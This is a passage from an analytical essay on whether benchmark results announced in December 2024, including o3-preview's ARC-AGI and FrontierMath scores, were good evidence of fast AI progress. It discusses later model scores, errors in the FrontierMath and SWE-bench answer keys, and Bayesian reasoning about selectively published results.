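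In December 2024, Chollet said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it points out that ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. But for its next tests it is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves, neither of which is easy for ordinary people. Chollet's forecast was right when he made it, but it is now less clear how much longer it will hold.

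ARC Prize's expectations for ARC-AGI-3 were less accurate. It expected that AI would still need many more actions than people once AI could finish the games, but in the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

In the same table, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1, slightly more than o3-preview's high-compute run, but only 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% and 2.55% on the same two tests. A model can do as well as o3-preview on the grid puzzles and still fail almost completely at learning an unfamiliar game. Officials who took o3-preview's 87.5% as evidence that o3 could adapt to new situations in general inferred too much from it.

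### Whether progress accelerated

Scores on difficult mathematics also rose a great deal. OpenAI's o3-preview had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3. OpenAI later reported 31.0% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 40.3% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and Epoch AI measured 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro.

Scores rose much faster on Tier 4, but that separate set did not exist when OpenAI tested o3-preview, so its scores can't be combined with the 25.2% into a single trend. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. Epoch AI then recorded 13% for GPT-5 Pro, 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, solving 40 of its 41 private problems (two more are public). Epoch AI now lists a best score of 100%.

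Bengio's forecast that progress might remain fast was therefore right, at least for test scores. His suggestion that it might accelerate is harder to judge from individual tests, since scores tend to jump on whichever test models have just become able to solve. The Epoch Capabilities Index partly avoids this problem by combining many tests on one scale, so that models can be compared even if they were evaluated on different tests.

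In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on this index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. That acceleration began eight months before OpenAI announced o3. The best score later rose from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to 173 by late November 2026, or about 18 points a year. This is slightly faster than Epoch AI's earlier estimate, but a rate calculated from two scores depends heavily on which two are chosen.

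o3-preview fits this history better as one result of a faster trend than as the start of one. Bengio could not have known this, because Epoch AI's analysis used data up to December 2025. But it changes what the word "accelerate" can mean. Compared with 2023, progress after the broadcast was much faster. Compared with the months just before the broadcast, it was about the same or a little faster.

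### Faults in the tests

All these trends depend on the tests having been marked correctly, and two of the five tests in Bengio's chart had serious faults. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of FrontierMath problems contained errors, and in October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 problems across the four tiers and removed 12 more, together 42% of the original 350.

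The corrections raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The higher scores make sense, because errors in an answer key mostly cause correct answers to be marked wrong. GPT-5 scores 22% on the corrected Tier 4, while the more powerful GPT-5 Pro scored only 13% on the old version. Epoch AI also lists 55% for GPT-5 on what is probably the corrected version of Tiers 1–3, about twice its earlier score, although a higher token limit may explain part of the increase.

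The December score of 25.2% may therefore have been too low. If a third of the problems OpenAI used could not be answered as written, about the share Epoch AI's review had flagged, o3-preview solved about 38% of the rest (25.2 divided by two-thirds). The same correction would raise the earlier models' 2% to 3%, so the jump would still be large.

The errors also distorted Epoch AI's estimate of what current models could solve. In October 2025, it pooled 127 runs of various models and found that they had solved 57% of the problems at least once. It estimated that this share would not exceed 70% no matter how many times the runs were repeated. After allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, it concluded that about 20% were likely too hard for current models. Many of those were probably faulty instead.

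SWE-bench, the test of real software problems in Bengio's chart, had a different mix of faults. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified, a vetted subset of those problems, no longer measured coding ability. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 of the subset's 500 problems, all ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

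These two faults push scores in opposite directions. If the faulty checks on about 82 problems rejected every correct solution, a model that solved everything else would score about 84%. The best score Epoch AI lists is 83%. However, a model that had memorised the accepted answers could pass problems it was unable to solve. The scores in Bengio's chart may therefore have been too high or too low, and readers in January 2025 could not have known which.

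### Research and paid work

GPT-6 Astra has a near-perfect score on problems that Epoch AI calls research-level, but it solved only two of the 68 unsolved problems (3%) in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). The paper tested five AI models on conjectures posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Bloom chose from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, on a budget of $300 per problem.

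The comparison is harsh on the model, because mathematicians had not solved these problems either, and settling two of them automatically would have seemed extraordinary in December 2024. The test shows how much harder it can be to settle an open question than to find a known answer. There is no score for o3-preview, so the test does not show how fast the ability to settle open questions has grown.

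Scores on work tasks have risen along with the test scores. OpenAI uses a test called GDPval to compare its models' output with that of professionals on well-specified tasks from 44 occupations. GPT-5 won or tied 38.8% of the time, and four months later GPT-5.2 Thinking did so 70.9% of the time. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Epoch AI lists this length as 3 hours 23 minutes for GPT-5 and 17 hours 25 minutes for the best model by November 2026.

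GDPval is OpenAI's test of its own products, and its tasks are more clearly specified than much real work. Still, these results are evidence that useful abilities improved as benchmark scores rose, though the Erdős result is a reason not to assume that the two rise equally fast.

### Why a correct forecast does not settle the matter

It is tempting to conclude that because progress stayed fast, the December scores must have been good evidence that it would. That doesn't follow. A piece of evidence is only as strong as the difference between how likely it was if the forecast was true and how likely it was if the forecast was false. In the usual notation:

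odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | fast progress) / P(evidence | slow progress)

How much a test score should change an official's forecast depends on how the test was run, as an example with invented probabilities shows. Suppose an official in December 2024 thought fast progress had a 60% chance, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose also that a result like ARC Prize's had an 80% chance of appearing if progress was fast and a 20% chance if it was slow. The result is four times as likely under fast progress, so the odds rise to 6 to 1, or 86%. Now suppose a company had access to a test, could choose its own settings and could publish only good results. Suppose it would have announced an impressive FrontierMath score 80% of the time if progress was fast and 60% of the time if it was slow. That announcement is only 1.33 times as likely under fast progress, so the official should move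 from 60% to just 67%.

Nothing that happened in 2025 or 2026 changes those ratios. An official who ignored both scores and expected recent progress to continue would have made the same forecast as Bengio and been equally right. One correct forecast is also very weak evidence, particularly when it was hedged with "may".

Later results can still provide some evidence about whether o3-preview worked out its answers or remembered them, as Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's 29% does for FrontierMath. GPT-6 Astra's Tier 4 result provides almost none, because a model built almost two years after o3-preview would probably have solved those problems either way.
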